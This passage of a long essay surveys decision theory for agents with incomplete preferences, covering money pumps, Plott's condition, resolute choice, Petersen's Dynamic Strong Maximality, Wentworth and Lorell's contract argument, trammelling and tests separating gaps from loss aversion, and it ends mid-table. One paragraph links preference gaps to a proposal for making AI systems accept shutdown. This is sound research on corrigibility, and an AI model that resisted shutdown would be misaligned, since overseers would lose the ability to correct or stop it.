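Under the status quo rule, the result depends on the order in which the agent sees the options, because the agent keeps whichever of mushroom and pepperoni it starts with. Fixing the order doesn't restore Plott's condition. Suppose the agent considers the pizzas in the order A, B, A+ and treats the first one it sees as its status quo. Given all three, it starts with A, refuses B, and accepts A+. But if B and A+ are in one heat and A is in the other, B wins the first heat because the agent sees it before A+. In the final, the agent sees A before B and keeps A, although it prefers A+.

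Maximality has its own difficulty, because the proof relies on carrying every option that survives an earlier choice into the final one. An agent trading pizzas can hold only one of them. Suppose it takes B when offered A+ or B, and then has to choose between B and A. Maximality permits A, even though A+ was available at the start. Each trade discards options that the agent might need for later comparisons, which is a reason to compare plans before trading.

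### Choosing by several complete rankings

Mark Aizerman and Andrey Malishevski proved in 1981 that a choice rule satisfies Plott's condition exactly when there is a list of complete rankings, without ties, such that the rule permits an option if and only if at least one ranking puts it first on the menu. The result applies to rules that choose from a finite set and always permit at least one option.

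For maximality, the rankings can be the completions of the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers something on the menu to x, every completion ranks that option above x, so none puts x first. If the agent prefers nothing on the menu to x, we can draw an arrow to x from everything else on the menu without creating a cycle, for the same reason as with Wentworth's committee. Some completion therefore puts x first.

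Each member of this committee nominates a favourite, though, whereas Wentworth's members veto changes. Nominating can require more members than vetoing. Suppose an agent has gaps between mushroom, pepperoni and olive. Two members are enough for the vetoes if one ranks the toppings mushroom, pepperoni, olive and the other ranks them in reverse. But neither would nominate pepperoni, which maximality permits the agent to choose, so the nominating committee needs a third member who ranks pepperoni first.

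A smaller committee of nominators can still satisfy Plott's condition, but it follows a stricter rule than maximality. *Knightian decision theory* left open a choice of this kind for agents with several probabilities. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) contrasts maximality with E-admissibility, a rule that the philosopher Isaac Levi recommended. E-admissibility permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility under at least one of the agent's probabilities. Suppose the agent with probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 can have a ticket that pays 100 if the event occurs, a ticket that pays 100 if it doesn't, or 45 in cash. Each ticket is worth between 40 and 60, so the agent doesn't prefer either ticket to the cash, and maximality permits all three. But at every probability, at least one of the tickets is worth 50 or more, so E-admissibility excludes the cash.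 Two agents with the same gaps can therefore choose differently from the same menu, even though neither agent's choice depends on the order of comparison.

### Rules that look back

An agent that has picked a good plan still has to carry it out. In the souring tree, an agent that has swapped A for B may still accept A−, a mushroom pizza minus a penny, if it applies maximality only to the remaining options.

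Thornley's rule excludes A−, because the agent may not choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. He also argues that the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now has to choose between C and D. If it prefers A to C, the rule requires it to take D. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred C to D. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer A to D, so it would have foreseen that both options were worse than A and would have taken A.

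Resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen developed in 1990, is a more demanding alternative. The agent chooses the best plan at the start and then carries it out. In David Gauthier's version, it follows the plan even if it would later prefer something else. A resolute agent never plans to get A− in the souring tree or to keep A in the sweetening tree, so it avoids both mistakes.

*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes the fundamental problem with this approach as psychological feasibility, since it isn't clear why someone would carry out a plan they no longer like. The paper models the agent as a series of selves, who can cooperate by ruling out some decisions in advance or by obeying their predecessors up to a point. According to *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating*, the economist Robert Strotz suggested in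 1956 that nobody could carry out such plans without a binding device, while McClennen and Mark Machina argued that people could do without one.

This problem is much less serious for the pizza agent than for someone who plans to stop after one drink but then wants another. When the pizza agent holds B, it does not prefer A− to B, so it can refuse A− without giving up anything it would rather have.

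### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule that combines a comparison of plans with a memory of earlier ones. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), an agent may follow a plan from its present position exactly when:

- (a) the plan is strongly maximal among the plans now available, and
- (b) no other such plan was strictly better than it at an earlier step.

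Clause (b) has to cover plans the agent has already passed up, or it couldn't exclude A− in the souring tree. At the start of that tree, the agent may plan to end with A or B, but A− fails clause (a) because the agent prefers A. If the agent swaps A for B, the remaining options are B and A−. The agent has a gap between them, so both satisfy clause (a). But the plan of keeping A was available earlier and is better than the plan of getting A−, so A− fails clause (b) and the agent keeps B.

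In the sweetening tree, clause (a) alone determines which plans are allowed. The agent can keep A, swap it for B and stop, or swap it for B and then for A+. Clause (a) rules out the first plan because the third is better. The agent has no preference between the other two, so both are allowed. It therefore swaps A for B, and may then either keep B or swap it for A+.

| Rule | Menu of A, B and A+ | Souring tree | Sweetening tree |
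|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Maximality or strong maximality, at each step | B or A+ | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
| Status quo rule, starting with A | A+ | A | A |
| Thornley's rule, with maximality | B or A+ | A or B | A, B or A+ |
| Resolute choice | B or A+ | A or B | B or A+ |
| DSM | B or A+ | A or B | B or A+ |

The last two rules allow the same results but differ in whether the agent may change its plan along the way. A resolute agent that sets out for A+ has to continue to A+. An agent that follows DSM can change its mind when it gets to B, since it could have planned to stop there. Petersen describes clause (b) as a partial tie-breaker because it applies only when the agent's current preferences leave several options open.

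DSM is close to what Bewley had already recommended for offers that an agent foresees. His agent adopts an undominated plan and then treats it as its status quo. But DSM doesn't attach the agent to a particular plan, so it doesn't need a separate assumption of inertia.

### Agents that look ahead in different ways

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. He calls it opportunistic if its rule also never permits it to accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. The pizza agent with its status quo rule is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

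Petersen's first result doesn't require foresight. If an agent has Suzumura-consistent preferences, applies strong maximality to each choice separately, and faces no chance events, nobody can force it into a loss. A forcing pump would need a cycle of weak preferences that includes at least one strict preference, and Suzumura consistency rules out such cycles. The agent can still end up with a loss without being forced, as in the souring tree. To rule that out, Petersen adds DSM and considers the three main theories of how an agent should look ahead.

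A naive agent surveys the tree at each step, picks a plan it likes, and takes the first action, without asking whether it will later follow through. Petersen proves that if such an agent knows the tree and uses DSM, it may follow a plan now exactly when it may continue with that plan later. It can reach every outcome that is strongly maximal in the whole tree, and no others, so it is opportunistic.

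He extends this to trees with chance events, under three assumptions. The first is that the agent evaluates a plan by averaging over what it would do in each contingency. If its preferences are incomplete, it prefers one plan to another only when every utility function that represents its preferences ranks that plan higher. The second is that its preferences between ways of continuing don't change as it moves through the tree. The third is that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A seller who makes a second offer only if he predicts that the agent will accept it would violate the third assumption.

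Chance affects what counts as a missed gain. Take the committee of two whose members value their favourite topping at 2, the other at 1, and a penny at 0.01. Suppose that after swapping A for B, it is offered A+ with probability r. Swapping and then accepting A+ if it is offered is worth 2.01r + (1 − r) to the mushroom lover, who gets 2 from keeping A. So this plan is better for both members only if r is above about 0.99. At any lower probability, DSM allows the committee to keep A, and it isn't passing up a sure gain, because swapping might leave it with pepperoni.

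A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards from the end of the decision tree. When several options are permissible at a later step, the agent supposes in turn that it will choose each one, then compares the results. If its preferences are transitive and it knows the tree, this is Plott's procedure of heats and finals, so an agent that keeps track of every winner finds exactly the plans that maximality permits.

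Without transitivity, backward induction can lead an agent to take one option when it could have had another that it prefers. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has a gap between X and Z. It first chooses between taking Z and going on to a choice between X and Y. It predicts that it would take X over Y, so it compares Z only with X, finds a gap, and may take Z. It could have planned to get Y, which it prefers to Z, but backward induction eliminated Y before the agent could compare the two. These preferences are Suzumura consistent, and strong maximality applied to all three options together permits only X.

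Petersen proves that strong maximality therefore doesn't guarantee opportunism for sophisticated agents. He traces the failure to strong maximality's lack of a property called Set Expansion. This property requires that if a rule permits two options from a menu, adding more options never excludes only one of the two. Here strong maximality permits X and Z from the pair, but only X when Y is added. Petersen then proves that backward induction with DSM does reach a strongly maximal outcome when the agent knows the tree. With chance events, he proves that the agent's permissible plans remain consistent over time, and he no longer needs to assume that probabilities are independent of its plans.

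He gives no formal proof for resolute agents, because the result follows from the definition. An agent that picks an undominated plan and carries it out never follows a plan that looked worse at the start.

The precise statements and proofs are in the final version of the paper, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, which Petersen lists as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. Its abstract on PhilPeople describes a search for the most permissive preference-based rule for an agent with incomplete but transitive preferences. For such agents, strong maximality is the same as maximality, and the trouble with X, Y and Z can't arise.

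If an agent with gaps knows what it might be offered, these theorems answer the claim that it must either risk losses or miss gains. They don't cover every unexpected offer. Suppose the agent in the sweetening tree thinks pepperoni is the last offer. DSM allows it to keep A, and it may then discover that it could have had A+. Petersen replies that an agent that is exactly indifferent between A and B can make the same mistake, so completing the preferences wouldn't help.

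### What the agent has to remember

Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, examines a puzzle due to Brian Hedden in which the agent starts with nothing it could keep. You have no preference between a safari and a scuba holiday, and adding $50 of spending money to either one wouldn't change that. On Monday, you put $50 in either the safari box or the scuba box. On Tuesday, you choose a box and keep what's inside. If you put the money in the safari box and then take the scuba box, you get a scuba holiday without the $50, when you could have had the same holiday with the money. But on Tuesday you have no preference between scuba and a safari with $50, so taking scuba looks permissible.

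Bradley presents this as a conflict between three claims. The first is that preferences can be incomplete, the second is that an agent may choose any option as long as it prefers nothing else available, and the third is that it is wrong to take the box without the money. Hedden seems inclined to reject the third claim. Adam Elga and Martin Peterson reject the first. Thornley's rule, resolute choice and DSM are incompatible with the second, because they make Tuesday's choice depend on what happened on Monday.

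Elga objects that your options on Tuesday are the same whether or not you faced a choice on Monday. If someone just offered you scuba or a safari with $50, you could take either, so he doesn't see why a past decision should change what is rational now, unless it has changed what you prefer. This is the separability principle that Gustafsson relies on. Hedden supports it by arguing that what is rational for you should depend only on your present state of mind.

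Seamus Bradley rejects the reply that the options aren't the same, because scuba after putting the money in the safari box is different from scuba on its own. The two holidays have identical futures and differ only in their pasts, and someone who accepts separability has no reason to care about that difference.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson also object that choosing against your preferences to honour a plan seems to conflict with what a preference is. This has some force against Gauthier's kind of resoluteness, but much less against DSM. An agent that takes the safari with $50 isn't choosing against any preference it has on Tuesday. It uses its memory of Monday to settle a question that its preferences leave open. It doesn't need to remember much, either. If it knows the whole tree, it can start by listing the outcomes that DSM permits, then choose anything on the list that it can still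 reach.

Looking back also seems reasonable given what the agent is trying to avoid. Ending up with A− is a loss only by comparison with A, which is no longer available when the agent makes its last choice. An agent that treats both sides of every gap as permissible and considers only the options still ahead can't notice this loss. To avoid it, the agent would have to fill the gaps in some fixed way or remember something about what it gave up.

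Even so, a defender of gaps who adopts such a rule concedes that the agent's choices depend on hidden state, in Wentworth's sense. Imagine two agents with the same preferences, each holding a pepperoni pizza and each offered a mushroom pizza minus a penny. The first has just given up a mushroom pizza for the pepperoni, so under DSM it refuses. The second has never had a mushroom pizza, so it may accept. Only their histories differ, and those are not among the things being traded. Toby Handfield, in *Decisions, history, and incommensurate value*, also classes the status quo rule as a strategy that depends on history, along with the habit of sticking with something because of what one has already spent on it.

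This concession is limited, because the agent's preferences are still path-independent, and so is the set of plans it may choose at the start. History affects its choices only once it begins to act. A single agent with a good memory can keep the record, without any internal party that holds a veto. DSM therefore supports Wentworth's claim that such agents have hidden state, but not his claim about subagents.

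An agent can also pass Hedden's test without consulting the past. Sarah Moss suggests that an agent making a decision identifies with one completion of its preferences and chooses what is best according to that completion. Someone who puts $50 in the safari box would thereby come to prefer the safari, and if they keep that ranking, they will take the money on Tuesday because they want to. Their choice then depends only on their present preferences, as Elga requires, but they no longer have a gap in their preferences between the two boxes.

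## Whether an agent with gaps will commit itself to complete preferences

An agent that adopts one completion of its preferences and keeps to it, as Moss suggests, ends up without gaps. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with gaps have a reason to do something like this. Wentworth had defended such agents four years earlier, and he credits Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with changing his mind. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* comes from the same dispute, which began in a public debate between Wentworth and Yudkowsky.

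Wentworth says his earlier model went wrong because it let committee members trade goods but not make contracts. A member who can veto a change can also agree in advance not to veto it, in return for a similar promise from another member. All the members might then do better than they would by vetoing whatever they dislike.

### The contract

Wentworth and Lorell imagine sharing a pizza. Their utilities are:

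| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. So the pair has gaps between anchovy and mushroom and between anchovy and pepperoni.

Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if they contain this pattern, in which the agent prefers B to A but has a gap between C and each of them. The small-improvement test is a test for the same pattern. If the menu has only plain cheese, mushroom, pepperoni and both toppings, the pizza agent's preferences contain a single gap, so they aren't strongly incomplete. They become strongly incomplete if we add pepperoni plus a penny, which the agent prefers to pepperoni but not to mushroom.

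Under the contract, John gives up his veto over swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his veto over swapping anchovy for pepperoni. This fills both gaps, so the pair now ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

Suppose John and David have these utilities and are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. They then get a single offer, which is anchovy if they have mushroom and pepperoni if they have anchovy. If they would refuse both offers, John expects (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5 and David expects (1 + 3)/2 = 2. If they would accept both, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, so John expects 2 and David expects 2.5. Each therefore gains 0.5 by signing before they know which pizza they will start with. Signing leaves their chance of anchovy the same and replaces their chance of mushroom with an equal chance of pepperoni.

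The contract doesn't always work in this simple form. If they start with anchovy three quarters of the time, refusing both offers gives John 1.25 and David 2.5. Accepting both gives John 2.5 but David only 2.25, so David wouldn't sign.

Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomize. John gives up his veto for certain, but David gives up his with probability 1/3, decided by a random number drawn as soon as they sign. They then get anchovy three quarters of the time, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time. John now expects 1.5 and David 2.75, so each gains 0.25. Any probability between 1/6 and 2/3 makes both better off than refusing. John prefers a higher probability and David a lower one, so they still have to bargain over it.

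### Why only utility maximizers would be stable

The same trick works for any A, B and C that fit the pattern, as long as the agent might receive both kinds of offer. The agent accepts C in exchange for A with one probability, and B in exchange for C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more common, and raising the second makes it less common.

The probabilities of swapping A for C and of swapping C for B both start at 1. If this makes C more likely than it was originally, the agent can lower the probability of swapping A for C. At 0, C would be less likely than it was originally, so at some value in between it is exactly as likely. If C is less likely when both probabilities are 1, the agent can lower the probability of swapping C for B instead. Either way, C ends up as likely as before, and some of the probability of A has moved to B, which the agent prefers.

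Preferences that aren't strongly incomplete can be represented by a utility function. If the agent has no preference between X and Y, or between Y and Z, it can't have one between X and Z, because Y would then serve as C. We can therefore sort the options into groups, with no preferences inside any group.

Now suppose the agent prefers X to Y, and X′ is in the same group as X. It must have some preference between X′ and Y, or these three options would form the forbidden pattern. It can't prefer Y to X′, because by transitivity it would then prefer X to X′. So it prefers X′ to Y. The same reasoning applies to everything in Y's group, so the groups form a single line, and we can number them. (A utility maximizer of this kind might refuse to swap two tied options in either direction. Wentworth and Lorell think this makes no practical difference, because a small incentive would get it to trade.)

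They conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because some contract always improves on them, and that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximize utility.

A commenter pointed out that a randomized contract can still waste opportunities. Suppose that offers of pepperoni for anchovy come three times as often as offers of anchovy for mushroom, and David gives up his veto with probability 1/3. The pair might swap mushroom for anchovy, get an offer of pepperoni, and turn it down two times out of three. Wentworth replied that he needs only the claim that some contract improves on strongly incomplete preferences, not that this contract is the best one.

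### Four policies, three rankings

If mushroom and anchovy are equally likely at the start, John and David have four possible policies.

| Policy | Ends with | John | David | Ranking that produces it, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | mushroom or anchovy | 1.5 | 2 | none |
| Accept only anchovy | anchovy | 1 | 3 | anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom |
| Accept only pepperoni | mushroom or pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 | pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy |
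| Accept both offers | anchovy or pepperoni | 2 | 2.5 | pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom |

Refusing both is the only dominated policy, because accepting both is better for John and for David. It is also the only policy that no completion of their preferences produces. A complete ranking that led them to refuse both would put mushroom at least as high as anchovy, and anchovy at least as high as pepperoni. By transitivity, it would put mushroom at least as high as pepperoni, but John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. The other three policies come from rankings that put pepperoni above mushroom, with anchovy at the top, bottom or middle.

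Wentworth takes this to mean that the pair must act as if its preferences were complete to avoid a dominated policy. Thornley objected that *Why Not Subagents?* considers only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, in which the agent judges each offer as it comes and any member who would lose vetoes it. He proposed a rule called Caprice, which rules out a series of trades if another available series is at least as good according to all the agent's utility functions and better according to at least one. The agent may then choose any remaining series. Caprice rules out refusing both offers and permits the other three policies, as does any rule that compares whole plans by what each member expects. An agent that follows such a rule has nothing to gain from the contract.

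They agree on which policies are acceptable, but disagree on whether following one of several permitted plans means an agent has complete preferences.

The permitted policies match complete rankings because every undominated policy maximizes some weighted average of the members' utilities, if the members agree about the probabilities and can randomize between policies. The proof is like that of the complete class theorem. In this example, accepting only anchovy is best if John's weight is below 1/3, accepting both is best if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and accepting only pepperoni is best if it is above 2/3. An observer could therefore explain each policy as maximizing a single utility function.

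Suppose John and David cannot randomize, and they start with anchovy three quarters of the time. None of the other three policies would leave them both better off than refusing both, so maximality permits them to refuse both, even though no complete ranking would lead them to do so. If they can toss a coin, the randomized contract becomes available, and maximality rules out refusing both.

Calling a policy dominated also assumes a way of comparing gambles. If the pair starts with mushroom, it keeps mushroom by refusing both and gets anchovy by accepting both. If the pair starts with anchovy, it keeps anchovy by refusing both and gets pepperoni by accepting both. In either case the pair has a gap between the two pizzas, so accepting both never gets it a pizza it prefers to the one it would have kept.

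*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the principle that an agent must prefer one gamble to another if it offers the same chances of outcomes the agent prefers, which rules out refusing both. The paper rejects a rival principle that allows an agent not to disprefer a gamble that can't lead to an outcome the agent disprefers. The rival principle seems to allow refusing both. A single agent with gaps and no subagents might have to decide between these principles, but John and David don't, because each can calculate an expected utility.

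### Whether foresight makes the contract unnecessary

Thornley put his objection as a dilemma. If an agent knows which offers are coming, it can plan ahead to avoid missing gains. If it doesn't know, it may miss a gain, but it won't know that it has, so it has no reason to change its preferences.

Wentworth replied that looking ahead isn't enough, because the agent also needs to know which trades will be available. When someone offers him and Lorell anchovy for their mushroom pizza, they don't know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni later. Thornley answered that the agent can assign probabilities to later offers, work out what it would do in each case, and compare the resulting gambles. This seems like a good answer, because the contract requires the same knowledge. Wentworth and Lorell couldn't choose the right probability for Lorell's veto without knowing how often each offer comes.

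Wentworth and Lorell admit that the members of their committee are inconsistent, because they ignore the future when they trade but consider it carefully when they sign the contract. They say this could still make sense if a designer, evolution or a training process shapes the preferences of an agent that is itself short-sighted. Thornley accepts that someone who designs a short-sighted agent might want to make its preferences complete, but he points out that this differs from the traditional claim that capable agents would notice their own losses and become utility maximizers.

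Completing an agent's preferences also doesn't make it plan ahead. Suppose that half the time it starts with mushroom pizza and can get mushroom plus a penny only by first swapping for pepperoni. The other half, it starts with pepperoni and can get pepperoni plus a penny only by first swapping for mushroom. Under the status quo rule, it misses the penny in both cases. Now suppose it commits to preferring pepperoni to mushroom, but cares more about pennies than about either topping. It gets the penny when it starts with mushroom, but when it starts with pepperoni, it refuses to swap for mushroom and misses the penny. An agent that plans ahead never ends up with just the pizza it started with, whether or not its preferences are complete.

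### What the contract requires

John and David have to sign the contract before they know which pizza they will start with. If they already have mushroom, the contract requires John to go from 2 to 1 and gives him nothing in return. If they already have anchovy, it requires David to go from 3 to 2. Each is willing to sign only because the other might be the one who ends up worse off.

They also need sufficiently similar beliefs. If the probability of starting with mushroom is s, accepting both offers changes John's expected utility by 2 − 3s and David's by 3s − 1, so John gains if s is below 2/3 and David gains if it is above 1/3. They would both sign if John thought s was 0.5 and David thought it was 0.6. But if John thinks it is 0.9 and David thinks it is 0.1, each expects to lose, and no choice of probabilities for the two vetoes would satisfy them both. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge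 this problem and suggest that people who disagree might use bets or insurance to make the deal work.

Money can remove both problems. Suppose a dollar is worth one unit of utility to each of them. If they have mushroom, David gains 2 from swapping it for anchovy and John loses 1, so David can pay John $1.50 to agree. If they have anchovy, John can pay David $1.50 to accept pepperoni. Each ends up 0.5 better off in either case, so they can wait to make a deal until they know which pizza they have, and their earlier beliefs about it don't matter.

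Someone also has to enforce the contract. Once John and David know which pizza they have, one of them would be better off breaking his promise. Two people might rely on a court or on their reputations, but two parts of one mind would need some other way to bind themselves. If each expects the other to break the contract, neither has a reason to sign it.

Finally, if the contract costs each of them more than 0.5 to arrange, they are better off keeping their vetoes. Most economists say that real markets have no representative agent, which in Wentworth and Lorell's terms means that the market's preferences are incomplete. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a third party could therefore write contracts that complete those preferences and charge for them, and they ask why economists who accept the premise haven't already become rich this way.

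One possible answer, from a commenter, is that people with private information can't always reach an efficient deal. Suppose David would gain 2 from swapping mushroom for anchovy, and he knows only that John's loss is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If David offers John a price p, John accepts with probability p/2, so David's expected gain is (2 − p)p/2, which is highest when p = 1. John then refuses whenever his loss is above 1, so half of the worthwhile deals don't happen.

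A different procedure might solve this particular problem, but a theorem due to Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite limits what any procedure can do when both sides have private information. A forum post, *Using Time Preference to sidestep the Myerson–Satterthwaite Theorem?*, gives it as the claim that no mechanism can have four properties together. These are that every worthwhile deal goes through, nobody gains by misreporting what they want, nobody loses by taking part, and the mechanism needs no outside money. (The theorem also assumes that the two sides can't be sure beforehand that a deal is worthwhile.)

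Private information is an obstacle to selling vetoes for money, but much less of one to the randomized contract. If David gives up his veto with probability 1/3, the contract replaces mushroom with pepperoni and leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged, so both of them are better off however much John hates anchovies or David loves them. They only need to know that they both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and how likely each starting state is. Private information might stop them from finding the best contract, but not from finding one that is better than refusing everything.

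The contract also has no benefit if one of the trades can never happen. If nobody will ever offer pepperoni for anchovy, John gets nothing for giving up his veto. A commenter gave the example of two people who each want to survive. If a deal requires one of them to die first, no later trade can bring that person back, so the deal can't be a step towards something they both prefer. Wentworth agrees that the argument is weaker in such cases. Completing the preferences then only adds a preference that the agent never acts on, and the agent is indifferent to adding it.

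### Agents with no members to make a deal

Petersen asked Wentworth for an example in which the agent itself, and not just its subagents, strictly prefers to commit itself. Wentworth expects that an agent will do so whenever subagents with the same preferences would make a deal, but said he hadn't worked through the mathematics.

The equal chance of mushroom and anchovy is such an example if the agent follows the status quo rule and compares gambles as John and David do. Without a commitment, the agent would refuse both offers, even though it prefers accepting both. An agent that chooses between plans has no such reason to commit itself, because it has already ruled out the policy that the contract improves on.

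But Thornley concedes that the agent may have no reason to keep its gaps either. An agent that comes to prefer mushroom to pepperoni will choose mushroom in future, and it doesn't currently regard that as worse than choosing pepperoni, so its preferences need not stop it from filling the gap. He mentions an argument by Tim L. Williamson that such agents will often want to keep their gaps, because filling them would change their choices between other options in ways that look bad to them now. Thornley wasn't convinced by the short version of this argument and had not yet read the longer one.

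### Trammelling

An agent might also lose its gaps without deciding to. Under DSM, it must not follow a plan if an earlier alternative was better, so the more options it turns down, the more it might have to rule out later. Trammelling is the process by which an agent comes to act, over a series of choices, as if its preferences were complete. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* examines how much trammelling can occur.

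Suppose first that the agent knows which offers it might face, or at least assigns probabilities to them. In a part of the paper written with Eric Chen, Petersen argues that no trammelling occurs beyond what was already present in the agent's choice of plan. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it prefers hay to water.

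This argument doesn't cover offers that the agent never considered. Petersen extends DSM to these cases by having the agent also consider what was available before the surprise. He proves that if the surprise brings no new outcomes, no trammelling occurs. For example, an agent might choose pepperoni over mushroom and then discover that it can still swap back. It may keep the pepperoni or take the mushroom, just as it could at the start. The proof relies on the fact that removing other options from a menu never makes a permissible option impermissible under strong maximality.

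New outcomes can cause trammelling. If the surprise offer is a mushroom pizza minus a penny, the agent has to keep the pepperoni, just as it would in the souring tree. It then acts as if it preferred pepperoni.

Petersen proves a limit to this. Suppose we can sort all outcomes into classes, so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two in different classes. The agent prefers nothing to the best outcome in each class, so nothing it has turned down can rule that outcome out. If there are n classes, the agent can therefore still choose among at least n outcomes, however many choices it has made.

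The guarantee can be fairly small. Suppose mushroom and pepperoni pizzas each come with 0 to 10 pennies, and no number of pennies settles the choice between toppings. There are two classes and 121 gaps. The theorem guarantees an open choice only between mushroom with 10 pennies and pepperoni with 10 pennies. After turning down mushroom with 9 pennies, the agent can never take mushroom with 8 or fewer.

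The assumption about classes is also quite restrictive. Suppose the agent can't compare mushroom with pepperoni, but would give up mushroom for pepperoni plus a hundred dollars. It can then compare pepperoni plus a hundred dollars with both mushroom and pepperoni alone, so we can't sort these outcomes into classes. The same problem arises when the menu includes plain cheese, which the agent can compare with everything.

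Another of Petersen's results, which doesn't need classes, guarantees that choice remains open between mutually incomparable options if the agent prefers no possible outcome to any of them. But John and David both prefer sausage to every other pizza, so the result doesn't establish whether their gaps between anchovy, mushroom and pepperoni will survive.

### Whether choosing a plan already completes the preferences

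Wentworth objected that these results depend on defining trammelling in the wrong way. As he understands DSM, the agent picks one of the permitted plans at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen doesn't count this as trammelling, because several plans were permitted and nobody could predict which one the agent would pick. Wentworth replied that by this standard, an agent whose preferences gradually became complete wouldn't count as trammelled either, as long as we couldn't predict how its gaps would be filled. In his view, DSM moves all of the trammelling to the start instead of preventing it. He cares about how the agent actually behaves, not about what it would have been permitted to do.

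Petersen replied that we can learn something about the agent from the set of permitted plans that we can't learn from its actual choice. Suppose the agent can have mushroom, mushroom plus a penny, or pepperoni, and it picks pepperoni. We can't infer that it prefers pepperoni to mushroom plus a penny, because it might choose differently if offered the same choice again. We can't infer indifference either, because adding a penny to the pepperoni might not make the agent prefer it to mushroom plus a penny. The agent has no reason to pay to move probability from one permitted outcome to another, and picking one of them doesn't change this.

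Wentworth then restated his question in terms of behaviour, asking whether an agent that follows DSM would still refuse to pay to switch in either direction across a gap, while paying for improvements on each side of it. This matters most for the proposal to use gaps to make AI systems accept being shut down. Petersen saw no sign in his results that the gap would disappear, but he hadn't yet worked out how DSM would interact with the proposal's other requirements.

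A single series of choices won't show whether an agent's preferences are complete. We also have to know what the agent would do in other situations. Thornley gave the example of an agent that swaps A for B, swaps B back for A, and then refuses to swap A for an improved version of B. He said that complete preferences couldn't explain this. Another commenter replied that they could if the agent preferred A to both versions of B and knew it could swap back.

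John and David's example supports Wentworth up to a point. Suppose they wait until they know which pizza they have and then pick any permitted plan that fits. If they have mushroom, they may refuse anchovy, as someone who accepts only pepperoni would. If they have anchovy, they may refuse pepperoni, as someone who accepts only anchovy would. They would then refuse whichever offer they got, which is the one policy that all the planning rules exclude. To be sure of avoiding it, they have to decide where to rank anchovy before they know which pizza they have, and stick to it. Someone who saw them respond to a single offer couldn't tell whether they had done so.

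Petersen argues that a plan fills only the gaps it has to. Deciding how to respond to these two offers doesn't commit John and David to any view about olives, and they could make a different plan next week. But this freedom is limited if they can foresee next week's offers. Suppose they face the same situation twice, and accept only anchovy in the first week and only pepperoni in the second. If their utilities add up over time, John expects 3.5 in total and David expects 4.5. Accepting both offers in both weeks would give John 4 and David 5. Each week's policy is undominated by itself, but the two together are dominated, so John and David would never combine them if they planned both weeks at once.

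## How to tell a gap from indifference, loss aversion or a cost of switching

A person who turns down a free swap may have a gap in their preferences, but they may also be indifferent, find swapping a bother, dislike giving things up, or not have thought about the offer. So far, we have mostly assumed that an agent has gaps and asked how it should act. Economists have also tried to find out whether people have gaps, which means ruling out the other explanations.

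### Five explanations for a refusal

Suppose someone with a mushroom pizza refuses to swap it for pepperoni, and would also have refused to swap pepperoni for mushroom. The small-improvement test can rule out indifference, but not a cost of switching. If the person would need 50 cents to make up for the effort of swapping, they will refuse to swap in either direction for a penny but agree for a dollar, just as someone with a gap might.

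We can separate these two by offering an identical mushroom pizza with a penny on top. Someone with a gap between toppings accepts, because the new pizza is the same and comes with money, but someone who minds the effort still refuses. (The very cautious agents that Echenique and colleagues describe might also refuse, but only if they are unsure how good the pizza is.)

Loss aversion is harder to separate from a gap. In *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (1991), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people judge an option by how it differs from a reference point, usually what they already have, and that losses count for more than gains of the same size. Suppose each topping is worth $1 and losses count double. Someone who swaps mushroom for pepperoni loses 2 and gains 1, so they want a bonus of more than $1 to swap, and the same bonus to swap back. This behavior fits the path-dependent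 description of the pizza agent, in which there is no gap.

If someone holds neither pizza, both are gains. A loss-averse person who values them equally then takes whichever one comes with a penny, but someone with a gap may still be unable to decide.

The person may also have no reason to think that a change would be better. Wang and Gilboa (2019), in *Rational status quo*, observe that people often stick to a status quo without explicitly reconsidering it, and ask when this is compatible with a fully rational model. Their decision-maker has several theories, including one that the current choice is best, and keeps that choice as long as this theory explains past cases better than any other. For example, a person who currently orders mushroom pizza might have one theory that mushroom is better and each diner has a 60% chance of saying so, and another that pepperoni is better and each diner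 has a 60% chance of saying that. If six out of ten diners recommend pepperoni, this result is 2.25 times as likely under the second theory as under the first, so the person switches. More evidence can end this kind of refusal to switch, which does not require a gap in the person's preferences.

The table shows what we should expect from a person who has refused both free swaps.

| Explanation | Small bonus for swapping | Starting with the other pizza | Small fee to choose later | Coin toss, holding neither pizza |
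|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | refuses | keeps it | may pay | may accept, even if one pizza comes with a penny |
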